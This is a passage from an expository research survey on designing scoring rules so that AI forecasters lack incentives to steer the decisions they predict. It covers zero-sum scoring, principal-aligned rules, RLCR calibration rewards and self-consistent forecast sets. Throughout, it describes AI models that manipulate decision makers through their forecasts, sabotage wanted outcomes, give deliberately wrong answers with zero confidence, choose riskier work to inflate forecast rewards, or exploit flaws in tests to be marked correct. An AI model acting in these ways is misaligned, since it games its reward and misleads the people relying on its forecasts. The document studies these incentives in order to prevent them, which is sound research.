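Under the theorem, forecasters have no strict incentive to be honest about options the decision maker doesn't take, but there is a limit to how far they can lie. Suppose plan B would succeed with probability 0.45 and an AI claims it would always fail. The rival AI can report 0.51 for plan B, which makes the company choose that plan, and expect to gain about 0.20.

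To give the forecasters a strict incentive to be honest, the decision maker can sometimes choose at random among the options. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' method, the decision maker can leave out any option they would never be willing to take, so the intensive care unit would not have to withhold care. Hudson proves that, if the random choice meets some mild conditions, the forecasters are honest about every option that has a chance of being chosen. Under another rule, the decision maker always takes an option on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. This makes honesty about every option the only equilibrium, but if the forecasts differ even slightly by accident, the decision maker may take a terrible option.

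The theorem's main weakness is that it assumes all forecasters have the same beliefs. Suppose one AI sincerely but wrongly believes that plan B would always fail. Its better-informed rival can still gain 0.20 by reporting 0.51, which leads the company to choose plan B even though plan A is better. Training two copies of one model against each other makes large differences in belief less likely, but no theorem yet covers forecasters with different information.

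The company can avoid this assumption by dividing the work between two AIs. One AI recommends a plan and is paid an amount equal to the benefit. The company commits to that plan before the other AI forecasts the result, and it rewards the forecast with an ordinary Brier score. The forecaster cannot influence the choice, so the two AIs do not need to have the same beliefs. However, the company again has to measure the benefit.

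### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small artificial world with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probability of each outcome. A simulated decision maker with random preferences tended to choose the actions that looked best given the forecasts.

Hudson trained the forecasting models on the logarithmic score. To create a strong incentive to steer, he let the training algorithm account for how each forecast changed the decision maker's choice, which ordinary training does not do directly. One group of models trained this way with no protection against steering. Two others used zero-sum scoring, one against an identical copy and the other against a slightly different forecast from the same model, produced by randomly switching off parts of the network.

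Without protection, the models became most accurate about the actions the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's benefit levelled off early. With either form of zero-sum scoring, accuracy improved both on the chosen actions and across all eight, and the benefit kept rising to a higher level. The unprotected models got worse because their errors reinforced themselves. The less accurate a model's forecast for an action was, the more training pushed the model to prevent that action from being chosen, so the error went uncorrected.

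In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and tried to train this out of them. Zero-sum scoring with two slightly different forecasts reduced steering faster and more completely than removing the incentive to steer. Competition against an identical copy did about as well as removing the incentive. The results changed little when the decision maker averaged the forecasts, when the Brier score replaced the logarithmic score, or when more than two forecasters competed.

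These experiments show that the method can work in training even if the forecasters disagree slightly. The decision maker normally had some chance of choosing any action, which made errors easier to correct than in the theorem's main case, but the results also held when it chose only from the better half of the actions. The experiments used a world with only eight actions, so they are weak evidence of how a capable AI would behave if it could reason about its rivals.

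### Forecasters that can also act

Zero-sum scoring removes the incentive to influence which option the decision maker takes. One objection is that a forecaster that can also act on the world could still beat its rival by making its own forecast come true. Suppose two AIs would both give an event a probability of 0.5. If one secretly raises the probability to 0.9 and reports 0.9, it gains 0.16 over its rival, the same as it would gain under an ordinary Brier score.

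Competition can even reward steering that an ordinary score would punish, because an AI can gain by surprising its competitor. If both AIs would report 0.9, one could secretly lower the event's probability to 0.5 and report 0.5. The event is now harder to predict, so the steering AI's Brier score falls by 0.16. But its rival's score falls by 0.32, so the steering AI again gains 0.16 relative to its rival.

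Hudson accepts that forecasters that can act have this incentive, but replies that a predictive model's only action, by default, is to make predictions. This is a reasonable defence for a model that produces only probabilities and whose forecasts affect the world only through the decision maker's choice, but not for an AI agent that can run software, send messages or spend money. For such an agent, the designer would need to prevent secret interference or restrict the questions to outcomes the agent cannot influence once the decision maker has chosen.

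### Comparison with leaving the steerable variable out

| Method | What it requires | What the AI reports honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Score only the unsteerable part | An outcome the AI cannot influence | That part only |
| Random choice with weighted scores | A known chance for every option | Forecasts for every option |
| Payment of the benefit plus a small accuracy score | A measurable benefit and a known gap between options | The best option and the forecast for it |
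| Estimated divergence | Repeated, independent outcomes | The forecast for the option taken |
| Zero-sum scoring | Forecasters with the same beliefs that cannot act | The best option and the forecast for it |

Leaving the steerable variable out requires the least cooperation from others. Most of the alternatives assume that the person who sets the reward also makes the decision, or at least knows how the decision maker will respond. A hospital can choose treatments by a fixed rule, but the designer who asks about the town's fair cannot make the council hold a lottery.

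When the reader controls the decision, a conditional forecast can be much more useful than a forecast of the unsteerable part. For example, a hospital needs to know how a treatment would change a patient's risk, and a forecast limited to things the treatment cannot affect would not help.

Conditioning helps less if people want to know the steerable variable itself. An AI might correctly report that a bank will fail if 30 per cent of its depositors withdraw their money and survive if only 5 per cent do. A depositor who reads this still has to guess how many others will withdraw. If the designer also asks the AI for that number and scores the answer for accuracy, the AI again has an incentive to influence how many depositors withdraw.

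## Rewards that pay only for wanted influence

Sometimes a designer would be happy for an AI system to influence an outcome, as long as it does so in the right direction. For example, a company that asks an AI how likely its new product is to launch successfully would welcome help with the launch but not sabotage. The company can still score the AI's forecast against the outcome of the launch if it uses a scoring rule whose best expected score, G, never rises when success becomes less likely.

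### A score for a wanted event

Let y be 1 if the wanted event happens and 0 if it does not, and let r be the reported probability. The rule is

score = 2ry − r²

which is the formula that elicited mean rainfall and the contrast in earlier examples. For a yes/no event, it equals the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 if the event happens. As noted earlier, this bonus leaves honest reporting optimal and makes G equal to p², where p is the believed probability, so the forecaster gains by making the event more likely. A false report lowers the expected score by (r − p)².

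Suppose the launch has a 0.4 chance of success. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster expects −0.24 and can raise this to 0 by ensuring the launch fails. Under 2ry − r², the same forecaster expects 0.16. Sabotage would reduce that to 0, and raising the chance of success to 0.6 would increase it to 0.36. After reporting 0.4, the forecaster receives 0.64 if the launch succeeds and −0.16 if it fails. For any report r, the reward is 2r higher if the launch succeeds, so the forecaster never does better if it fails.

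This protects the launch, but it does not guarantee an honest report if the report changes the outcome. In the bank example, the Brier score led the newspaper's AI to announce that a run was certain, which nearly made it so. If the newspaper instead applies 2ry − r² to the event that there is no run, the AI scores highest by announcing about a 2 per cent chance of a run. The true chance is then about 8 per cent, roughly as low as any announcement could make it, but depositors read a forecast that understates the risk by six percentage points.

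The exaggeration can be larger than under the Brier score. In the start-up example, the AI would announce that success was certain when the true chance was 77.5 per cent. Under the Brier score, it announced 80 per cent when the true chance was 72.5 per cent. The exponential rule described earlier keeps such errors smaller, and the incentive it gives the AI to steer is harmless if the event is wanted.

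### Recovering the forecast about the fair

The same idea can recover information the designer would otherwise have to give up. In the storm example, suppose the designer wants the town to cancel its fair in a storm and hold it otherwise. The designer can reward three reports separately, using the Brier score for the chance of a storm and 2ry − r² for each of the two wanted combinations, "storm, town cancels" and "no storm, fair goes ahead". The honest reports are 0.60, 0.54 and 0.32, which determine the rest of the table.

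When the designer scored the full table with the quadratic rule, the AI gained equally from every policy that made the town predictable. Now its gain depends on the policy:

| Town's policy after steering | Gain when scoring the full table | Gain when scoring the wanted combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels only in a storm | 0.116 | 0.126 |
| Always cancels | 0.116 | −0.034 |
| Never cancels | 0.116 | −0.234 |
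| Cancels only without a storm | 0.116 | −0.394 |

The AI can still gain by making one wanted combination more likely and the other less likely. Suppose it makes the council more nervous, so that the town cancels in every storm but also on more dry Saturdays. The probability of a storm with a cancellation rises from 0.54 to 0.60, and the probability of a dry Saturday without one falls from 0.32 to 0.22. The town now makes the right decision 82 per cent of the time instead of 86, yet the AI's expected score rises by about 0.014. The reward for a small increase in either probability is proportional to that probability, so the AI gains more by raising the one that is already higher.

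To prevent this, the designer can ask only for the probability that the town's decision will suit the weather, and score that with 2ry − r². The nervous council would then lower the AI's expected score from 0.86² to 0.82². But the reader no longer learns how the town's mistakes divide between the two kinds of weather.

### Principal-aligned scoring rules

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) study this problem in general in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*. One of their examples is a prediction market on terrorist attacks, which might give traders a reason to carry one out. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to take actions that harm the principal, the person paying for the forecast. They characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property.

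If the forecaster could bring about any distribution of outcomes, then under a principal-aligned rule G can depend only on the principal's expected benefit, and it must never fall as that benefit rises. Suppose the distributions P and Q are equally good for the principal but G is higher at Q. A forecaster at P would then gain by moving to a distribution very close to Q that was slightly worse for the principal. A principal-aligned rule has to exclude that move, so G must be equal at P and Q. The principal can therefore learn only the expected benefit, which is also the limit that Oesterheld and Conitzer found for expert advice.

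Shi and colleagues also find that more rules are possible when forecasters can take only some actions. In the storm example, the AI cannot influence the weather, so the designer can safely use the Brier score for the storm even though that score ignores the town's interests. If the AI could influence the town's decision only in storms, it could not trade storms for dry days, and all three reports would be safe to reward.

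Their model also allows for uncertainty about what the principal wants. If the principal might want the event either to happen or to be prevented, the score must not reward steering in either direction, so it again has to leave out the outcome.

### The cost of several forecasters

Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, a principal using a principal-aligned rule may in the worst case have to pay on the order of n times as much as under a mechanism without this protection.

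Such a comparison requires measuring how strongly a mechanism encourages forecasters to think before they answer. In an erratum, Shi and colleagues say that a rule provides incentive c if no fixed dummy report can guarantee a forecaster an expected payment within c of the best possible one. Under 2ry − r², the safest dummy report is 0.5. It lowers the forecaster's expected payment by (p − 0.5)², which is at most 0.25, so the rule provides an incentive of 0.25.

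Zero-sum scoring would be cheaper, because the forecasters' payments cancel out, but it brings back the incentive for sabotage. Suppose one employee reports a 0.6 chance of a successful launch, another reports 0.8, and each receives their own 2ry − r² score minus the other's. The first loses 0.12 if the launch succeeds and gains 0.28 if it fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this position to short-selling shares in the principal's project, and conclude that a mechanism for eliciting advice should not allow it. Paying each forecaster separately costs the principal more, since ten who are certain and right receive 1 each, for a total of 10.

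This cost could be decisive for a company hiring experts. It matters much less to an AI developer, because rewards in training are only numbers, so rewarding ten AI systems separately costs little more than making them compete.

### Confidence in one's own answer

A language model can sometimes choose the event it forecasts. If it answers a question and then reports how likely the answer is to be right, it can change that probability by giving a different answer.

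Under the Brier score alone, a model can often score highest by giving a nonsense answer. If its most plausible answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, giving that answer and honestly reporting 0.7 confidence scores −0.21 on average. Giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score of 0.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model they had already trained to answer questions correctly and trained it further with only the Brier score as its reward. It soon produced empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. That confidence was perfectly accurate because the model's accuracy had fallen to zero.

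Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a reward for being right. If q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

Since c² = c, this equals 2qc − q², the rule for a wanted event. G is p², where p is the chance that the answer is right, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be correct and report its true confidence. A fully confident answer earns 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, while a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.3 loses 0.09. The ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one does not distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge.

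### Training on correctness and confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset where each answer requires combining facts from two paragraphs. To give the model good reasons for doubt, they removed one of the relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They also tested the model on six datasets it had not trained on.

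| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness gave almost every answer a confidence of 90 to 100 per cent. On the other datasets, only about 30 per cent of its answers with a stated confidence of 80 to 90 per cent were right. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence with little loss of accuracy.

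A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, a model that was right 62 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it reported a confidence of 0.62 for every answer. The RLCR model's confidence did distinguish between them to some extent. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect answer from HotpotQA, the probability that the correct one had the higher confidence was 0.69. For the model trained only on correctness, it was 0.50, the same as chance.

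In mathematics, training with RLCR on 15,000 problems with numerical answers reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy stayed at about 73 per cent. Using a second model to judge confidence worked just as well there. On HotpotQA, the error also fell for two other small models, from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2 but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3.

Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward rather than from the analysis of its uncertainty that the model writes before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues removed this analysis, the error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only on correctness to write such an analysis reduced its error just slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

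They also tried keeping the Brier score but using it to train only the part of the response with the analysis and confidence. The score then does not directly train the answer, much as OpenAI's reward for confessions does not affect the reward for the main answer. This prevented the collapse, with an accuracy of 62.0 per cent and a calibration error of 0.08. So a designer can separate the two rewards instead of aligning them, although aligning them worked better in this experiment.

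RLCR still left large errors on unfamiliar questions. When the model answered the same question several times, its confidence in conflicting answers often added up to more than 1.

### Why the logarithmic score can fail

A designer might expect any strictly proper score to work in place of the Brier score. With the logarithmic score and the same bonus of 1 for a correct answer, the best expected reward is

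G(p) = p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Its slope is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative until p reaches 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. Below that point, raising an answer's chance of being right lowers its expected reward. An answer with a 0.2 chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.30, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, gets 0. That is more than the expected reward of any other answer whose chance of being right is below about 0.65.

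Damani and colleagues tested this in a guessing game with five options and hidden probabilities. The model saw up to five past draws and could either predict the next one or reply −1 with a confidence of 0. After training with the Brier version of the reward, it predicted correctly 34.4 per cent of the time. With the logarithmic version, it replied −1 nearly every time and never predicted correctly.

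The same change did much less harm on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5 per cent and the calibration error 0.07. With accuracy that low, the model must have faced many questions on which a deliberately wrong answer would have earned more. It apparently did not learn that strategy in training, whereas in the guessing game the instructions had pointed it out. A more capable model might find it unaided, so the HotpotQA result is weak evidence that the logarithmic version is safe.

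*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that RLCR resists this problem because the Brier score is bounded. But the bonus for a correct answer must also be large enough. If the designer doubles the weight on the confidence score and leaves the bonus at 1, the reward becomes c − 2(q − c)² and G becomes 2p² − p. An answer that is certain to be wrong then beats any answer with less than an even chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove a condition under which the bonus must be at least as large as the most by which the confidence score for a wrong answer can exceed that for a right one. This amount is 1 for the Brier score. It is infinite for the logarithmic score, unless the designer sets a lower limit on the confidence that a model may report.

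### Which questions leave the task undisturbed

Economists face the same problem when they ask people about their own performance. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) discusses a 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund in which people did arithmetic in groups of four and earned a bonus for correctly guessing their rank. In one version, only the top scorer earned anything for the arithmetic. Someone who expected to lose could do badly on purpose, guess last place and collect the bonus.

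In Pęski and Stewart's model, a person takes an action a, such as choosing an answer, and earns a payoff u(a, θ). The state θ is something the person cannot influence, such as which answer is correct. A researcher then asks the person for the expected value of a quantity X(a, θ), which may depend on the action. The question is "incentivizable" if some payment rule makes the truthful report the only best one without changing which actions are best in the task.

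They prove that this is always possible if the question is aligned with the task's payoff. In the simplest case, alignment means that

X(a, θ) = u(a, θ) + d(θ)

where the action does not affect the last term. The researcher may also rescale X or add a constant, even a different one for each action, because it is easy to convert the answers back.

The payment can again be 2rX − r², after adding a constant to make X positive. The highest possible expected payment is the square of X's mean. The mean of d(θ) is the same whatever the person does, so the action with the highest mean X also has the highest mean payoff. RLCR is the special case in which the task's payoff is 1 for a correct answer and the question is how likely the answer is to be correct, so X equals u.

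A researcher can run the same scheme as a lottery with a single prize. The person reports a probability r that their answer is correct, and the researcher draws a random number z between 0 and 1. If z is at most r, the person wins the prize if their answer is correct. Otherwise they win it with probability z. If the answer has probability q of being correct and the person honestly reports r = q, they win with probability (1 + q²)/2, so a better answer always raises their chance of winning.

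### Asking about regret

Because of this result, a researcher can always ask about expected regret, which is how much worse the person expects to do than someone who knew θ and chose the best action. Regret equals the best possible payoff minus the actual payoff. The person cannot change the best possible payoff, so negative regret is aligned with u in every task.

Suppose a navigation system must choose between a motorway and a back road. The motorway normally takes 30 minutes, but it takes 90 minutes if there is an accident, which has a probability of 0.3. The back road always takes 40 minutes.

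| Road | Average time (minutes) | Chance of being the faster road | Expected regret (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 48 | 0.7 | 15 |
| Back road | 40 | 0.3 | 7 |

The system should take the back road. But if it also earns 2ry − r² for reporting the chance that its choice will be faster, it earns 0.49 on average for the motorway and 0.09 for the back road, which might be enough to make it choose the motorway. A score for regret would favour the back road, because its average regret is eight minutes lower, the same as the difference in average time.

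The designer could avoid the problem here by asking for the chance of an accident, which the system cannot influence. That becomes impractical when θ has many possible values. For some such tasks, Pęski and Stewart prove that no reward rule works for the question about being right. One example is guessing a number from a list of at least four, when an exact guess earns full marks and a neighbouring number earns half.

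### Why a pass mark causes trouble

Questions about passing a test are especially troublesome. Pęski and Stewart imagine a person taking a test that asks the same four-option multiple-choice question four times. The task pays for each correct answer, and the researcher asks the person how likely they are to get at least one right.

Suppose the person gives one answer a 0.4 chance of being correct and each of the other three 0.2. Repeating the most likely answer four times gives an average of 1.6 correct answers but only a 0.4 chance of getting any right. Giving four different answers guarantees exactly one correct answer. Suppose each correct answer earns 1 and the forecast earns 2ry − r², where r is the predicted chance that at least one answer is correct and y is 1 if one is and 0 otherwise. Compared with repeating the most likely answer, giving four different answers then lowers the expected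 test reward by 0.6 and raises the expected forecast reward by 0.84.

Making the payment for the forecast smaller does not solve this, because even a very small payment distorts the answers of someone who is close enough to indifferent between them. At a tenth of the former payment, the gain falls to 0.084 and no longer outweighs the loss of 0.6. But someone who gives the likeliest answer a chance of 0.26 and the others about 0.247 each still gains more than they lose by spreading their answers. They lose only 0.04 on the test and gain about 0.093 on the forecast.

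Pęski and Stewart prove that no other payment rule works either for tests with at least three separate questions. The difficulty arises when two answers to a question are equally likely to be right. The task then pays the same for both, so the payment for the forecast must not favour either. But the chance of passing can differ between them, because it depends on how each answer relates to the others. Payments that also depended on which answers were right could offset some of these differences, but not all of them at once.

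The researcher can still ask for the expected total score, and can even ask how much the person expects to improve from the first half of the test to the second. If the reward for the forecast is small enough compared with the marks for correct answers, the person loses more than they gain by deliberately making mistakes in the first half to inflate the improvement.

The same distinction matters for an AI that writes software and earns a reward equal to the share of tests its program passes. Suppose it can write a program that is sure to pass six tests out of ten, or a riskier one that has a 0.55 chance of passing all ten and otherwise passes none. The first earns 0.6 and the second earns 0.55 on average. Also rewarding the AI for forecasting whether the program will pass every test adds nothing to the first and about 0.30 to the second, so the AI would choose the riskier program. Rewarding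 it instead for forecasting the expected share of tests passed would add 0.36 to the first and about 0.30 to the second, so it would still choose the safer program.

### Illegitimate ways to be marked correct

The main objection to all these rewards is that the AI earns them for whatever the scorer records as success, regardless of method. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 0.5 chance of passing the tests, and a program that exploits a flaw in the tests has a 0.9 chance. Under a reward for correctness alone, cheating raises the expected reward by 0.4. Under RLCR, it raises it by 0.9² − 0.5² = 0.56. RLCR gives a weaker incentive to cheat than the simpler reward when the chances of passing are low and a stronger one when they are high, because at a chance p of passing, the expected reward has slope 2p under RLCR and slope 1 under the simpler reward.

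The AI would also report a confidence of 0.9. That is an honest forecast of passing the tests, but a user would probably take it as the chance that the program works.

No other formula of this kind can remove the incentive, because if G rises with the chance of success, the AI gains by choosing whichever method is more likely to earn the mark. The designer has to change what counts as success. Suppose inspectors catch the cheating program some of the time and record it as a failure. Its chance of success is then 0.9 times the chance that they miss it, which is below 0.5 only if they catch it more than 44 per cent of the time.

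The existing results largely avoid this problem. Damani and colleagues found that errors in automatic marking could destabilise training in mathematics, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which software can check almost perfectly. Pęski and Stewart assume that the researcher observes the true state and that the person's action cannot change it. For a student who can influence whether they pass, Pęski and Stewart suggest treating the correct answers as the state. That works if the student can only change how much they study, but not if they can alter the answer key.

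A designer using such a reward therefore has to consider every way the AI could bring about the wanted event. For example, a hospital that rewarded an AI for its patients' survival would also reward it for sending the sickest ones elsewhere.

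## Reporting a range when the answer changes the outcome

To reward an AI for wanted influence, the designer must know which outcome is wanted. Designers may have no preferred outcome, or may not want to build one into the AI, and people may still need a forecast that will affect the outcome. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, the AI can steer the outcome by choosing which one to announce. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose freely among such self-fulfilling prophecies. Heitzig's 2026 proposal removes the choice by having the AI report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

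### Three forecasts that would all come true

Heitzig's example is a founder who asks an AI how likely their start-up is to succeed and whose conduct depends on the answer. If the AI announces a single probability p, the chance of success becomes

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1)

The forecasts 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are fixed points, so each would be true once announced. If the AI says nothing, the chance is 0.4, which is the baseline that a counterfactual oracle would report. Announcing 0.4 would make it false, because the chance would fall to about 0.31.

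As in the bank-run example, the forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier score, so rewarding accuracy gives the AI no reason to prefer the forecast that helps the start-up.

The AI can also announce a range. In the example, ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls the chance towards 0.4. After a range with midpoint m and width w, the chance is

(1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

If the AI announces several separate numbers, the founder reacts only to the lowest and highest.

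### Why the set must allow for narrower answers

Requiring only that the range contain the chance that results from announcing it would allow too many ranges. Announcing "0.85 to 0.95" makes the chance 0.87, and announcing "0.05 to 0.15" makes it about 0.12. Both ranges contain the chance that results, so the AI could still choose between helping the start-up and harming it.

Heitzig therefore requires strong self-consistency. The set must contain exactly the chances that would result from reporting the whole set, any part of it (including a single number), or nothing. A narrower answer then cannot produce a chance outside the set. Giving no answer would produce the baseline chance of 0.4, so the set must contain 0.4, which rules out both ranges above.

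### Why a smallest set exists

Let F(C) be the set of chances produced by all the answers that use only numbers from C. Strong self-consistency means that F(C) = C. Adding numbers to C never removes anything from F(C), because every earlier answer is still available. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, the equation F(C) = C therefore has a smallest solution.

For the proof, call a set C self-contained if F(C) lies inside C. The full range from 0 to 1 is one such set. Let I be the set of numbers that belong to every self-contained set. For any self-contained C, I lies inside C, so F(I) lies inside F(C) and therefore inside C. Since this holds for every such C, F(I) lies inside I. Then F(F(I)) lies inside F(I), which makes F(I) self-contained, so I lies inside F(I). Therefore F(I) equals I. Every other strongly self-consistent set is self-contained and so includes I.

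This argument holds however people react, so the set exists even if no single forecast would come true. In the Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast above 0.5 prevents the outbreak and a lower one allows it. If there would be many cases without a forecast, the smallest set consists of 0 and 1, which is self-consistent but gives the policy makers almost no information. If reports don't affect the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

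### The two candidate answers

The search for the start-up's smallest set begins with no answer, which gives 0.40. Announcing 0.40 gives 0.31. Announcing 0.31 gives 0.23, and announcing 0.31 and 0.40 together gives 0.27. Repeating this fills the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and leaves isolated points above it, up to 0.40. The set never reaches 0.8 or 0.9, because the baseline is below 0.8 and repeated announcements from the baseline lead down to 0.1.

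A set with gaps is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers allowing only intervals. The smallest answer is then the interval from the baseline to the equilibrium reached from it, provided that the chance varies continuously with a single-number forecast and never falls as that forecast rises. A range must also never produce a chance outside those that its individual values would produce. Repeatedly announcing the chance that the last announcement produced leads to the equilibrium. In this example, the sequence is 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and eventually 0.10.

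The second condition fails for some high forecasts because the founder dislikes ambiguity. For example, announcing "0.98 to 1" makes the chance 0.941, while announcing any single number in that range would make it at least 0.945. The smallest interval is still 0.10 to 0.40.

A small change in the baseline can change this answer a lot. If both conditions held, a baseline of 0.79 would give the interval 0.10 to 0.79, and a baseline of 0.81 would give 0.81 to 0.90. Heitzig's other candidate avoids this by using the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-fulfilling single forecast. In the example, that set is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

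| Announcement | Chance once announced | Self-fulfilling forecasts left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.8 and 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.1 and 0.8 |
| Smallest interval, 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Wider set, 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 | None |

The start-up's chance is almost twice as high under the wider answer as under the smaller one. Heitzig acknowledges that choosing between them is a real modelling decision. Whoever writes the rule, rather than the AI, now makes a choice that affects the start-up.

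One could object that a fixed rule might as well select a single forecast. If everyone agrees that success would be good, the rule could select 0.9, which would be true and would give the start-up a much better chance than either set. Bengio and colleagues would allow the software around their predictor to prefer the candidate with the lower predicted probability of harm. Heitzig's rule needs no agreement about what is good or harmful, but in this example it leaves the start-up with a lower chance of success.

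### Why ranges are hard to reward

A set of probabilities can also express a forecaster's own uncertainty. Someone with little evidence might put the chance of rain between 0.6 and 0.8 and refuse to be more precise. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, generalised the Brier score to forecasts with a lower and an upper probability. In the 2012 journal version they proved that no continuous scoring rule whose score is a single number is strictly proper for such forecasts. The philosopher Jim Joyce holds both that accuracy makes beliefs rational and that sets of probabilities represent beliefs better than single numbers do. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the 2012 result to argue that he cannot keep both views.

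Ranges can turn out to be right but be too wide to be useful, so checking whether they are right is not enough. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) shows that suitably calibrated ranges let someone predict limits on their total payoff from many bets. If 100 bets each pay 1 with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, the total should be between 50 and 70. But a range of 0 to 1 for every bet is always calibrated, and from it someone could predict only that the total will be between 0 and 100.

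Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, call a scoring rule proper if an honest range scores at least as well on average as any other report, whichever probability in the range is right. They prove that any such rule gives every forecast the same score. Comparing the reports "0 to 1" and "0.6" shows why. When 0.6 is right, "0 to 1" must score at least as well as "0.6" for a forecaster who can rule nothing out, and "0.6" must score at least as well as "0 to 1" for one who believes exactly 0.6, so the two reports have the same expected score. The same argument applies to every other probability, so "0 to 1" always scores as well on average as an honest precise forecast. This makes G a straight line and leaves no reward for knowing more.

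Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. Suppose this user acts on a weighted average of the two ends of the range and pays the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit. If the weights are always equal, "0.6 to 0.8" and "0.5 to 0.9" lead to the same decision and payment. If the user instead draws the weights at random after the report, either end may affect the decision and the payment. Singh and colleagues prove that the honest range is then the unique best report, provided that every weighting is possible and each probability has its own best action.

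The proof assumes that the forecaster resolves its own uncertainty with the same weights the user draws. An AI that acted as if it had a single belief of 0.7 would do best to report 0.7 alone. So if training produces systems that maximise their expected score under one probability distribution, this scheme gives them no reason to report a range.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep an ordinary strictly proper score and ask which single forecasts the forecaster would find acceptable. The result depends on how the forecaster makes decisions. Suppose it takes two experts' estimates of 0.2 and 0.6 equally seriously. If it accepts any forecast that is best under at least one estimate, it accepts only 0.2 and 0.6. If it rejects a forecast only when some alternative is better under both estimates, it accepts everything from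 0.2 to 0.6. If it maximises its worst expected Brier score, it accepts only 0.5. The method recovers the two original estimates only in the first case. Scoring a single forecast also does not reward the forecaster for listing the other acceptable forecasts honestly.

*How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the most closely related recent work on scoring sets of probabilities as mainly theoretical and lacking a fully operational protocol.

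### Scoring point predictions and computing the set outside the model

Heitzig avoids this problem because the set does not represent the AI's uncertainty. A neural network predicts a single probability of success for each hypothetical report, such as 0.22 if the AI announces "0.10 to 0.40". Separate software computes the set from these predictions and announces it. Once the outcome is known, an ordinary proper scoring rule scores the network's prediction for the report the software actually made.

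This resembles the division between the predictor and its surrounding software in the design by Bengio and colleagues. Heitzig requires that training never adjust the network based on which set the software selects, because the network could otherwise learn to influence that selection through its predictions.

The software can keep the calculation finite by allowing only certain endpoints, such as whole percentage points, and rounding outwards so that the answer is never too precise. For questions with several numbers to forecast, Heitzig gives a similar method that approximates the answer as closely as desired. The number of steps is limited, but each step may require considering a very large number of narrower answers.

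### Widening a report or leaving out an outcome

Heitzig's method still answers a question about an outcome the AI can steer, though less precisely, whereas leaving that outcome out of the score means giving up the question. If the founder should continue only when the chance of success is above 0.5, a range of 0.10 to 0.40 is enough to show that the founder should stop. That range is too wide to decide if the threshold is 0.3, and a range of 0.10 to 0.90 would be too wide for either threshold.

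Even with the wider report, an AI that could act on the company would gain by making the result predictable, because the software scores the network on whether the start-up succeeds. After the announcement of "0.10 to 0.40", an accurate prediction has an expected Brier score of about −0.17, which sabotage could raise to 0. Scoring only outcomes that the AI cannot influence removes this incentive as well as the incentive to steer through reports. Imprecision alone would not prevent steering through reports, as the one-word forecast about the two bridges showed. Heitzig's method relies on the fixed rule to take the choice of report away from the AI.

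The two methods also require different knowledge. A designer who leaves out steerable outcomes has to know which outcomes the AI can influence, while computing Heitzig's set requires the network to predict how people would react to each possible report.

### Learning reactions to reports never made

Heitzig leaves open how to learn these reactions when only the report actually made can be checked against an outcome. Errors in the other predictions can bring steering back. Suppose a network predicts that the start-up has a 0.1 chance of success whatever the software reports, even if it reports nothing. The software then announces 0.1, the chance becomes 0.1, and the only prediction that can be tested is exactly right. A network that always predicts 0.9 scores equally well and makes the start-up likely to succeed. Both have an expected Brier score of −0.09, against −0.17 for a network that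 predicts every reaction correctly and so leads to the smallest interval, so a developer who kept whichever network scored best in use would discard the accurate one.

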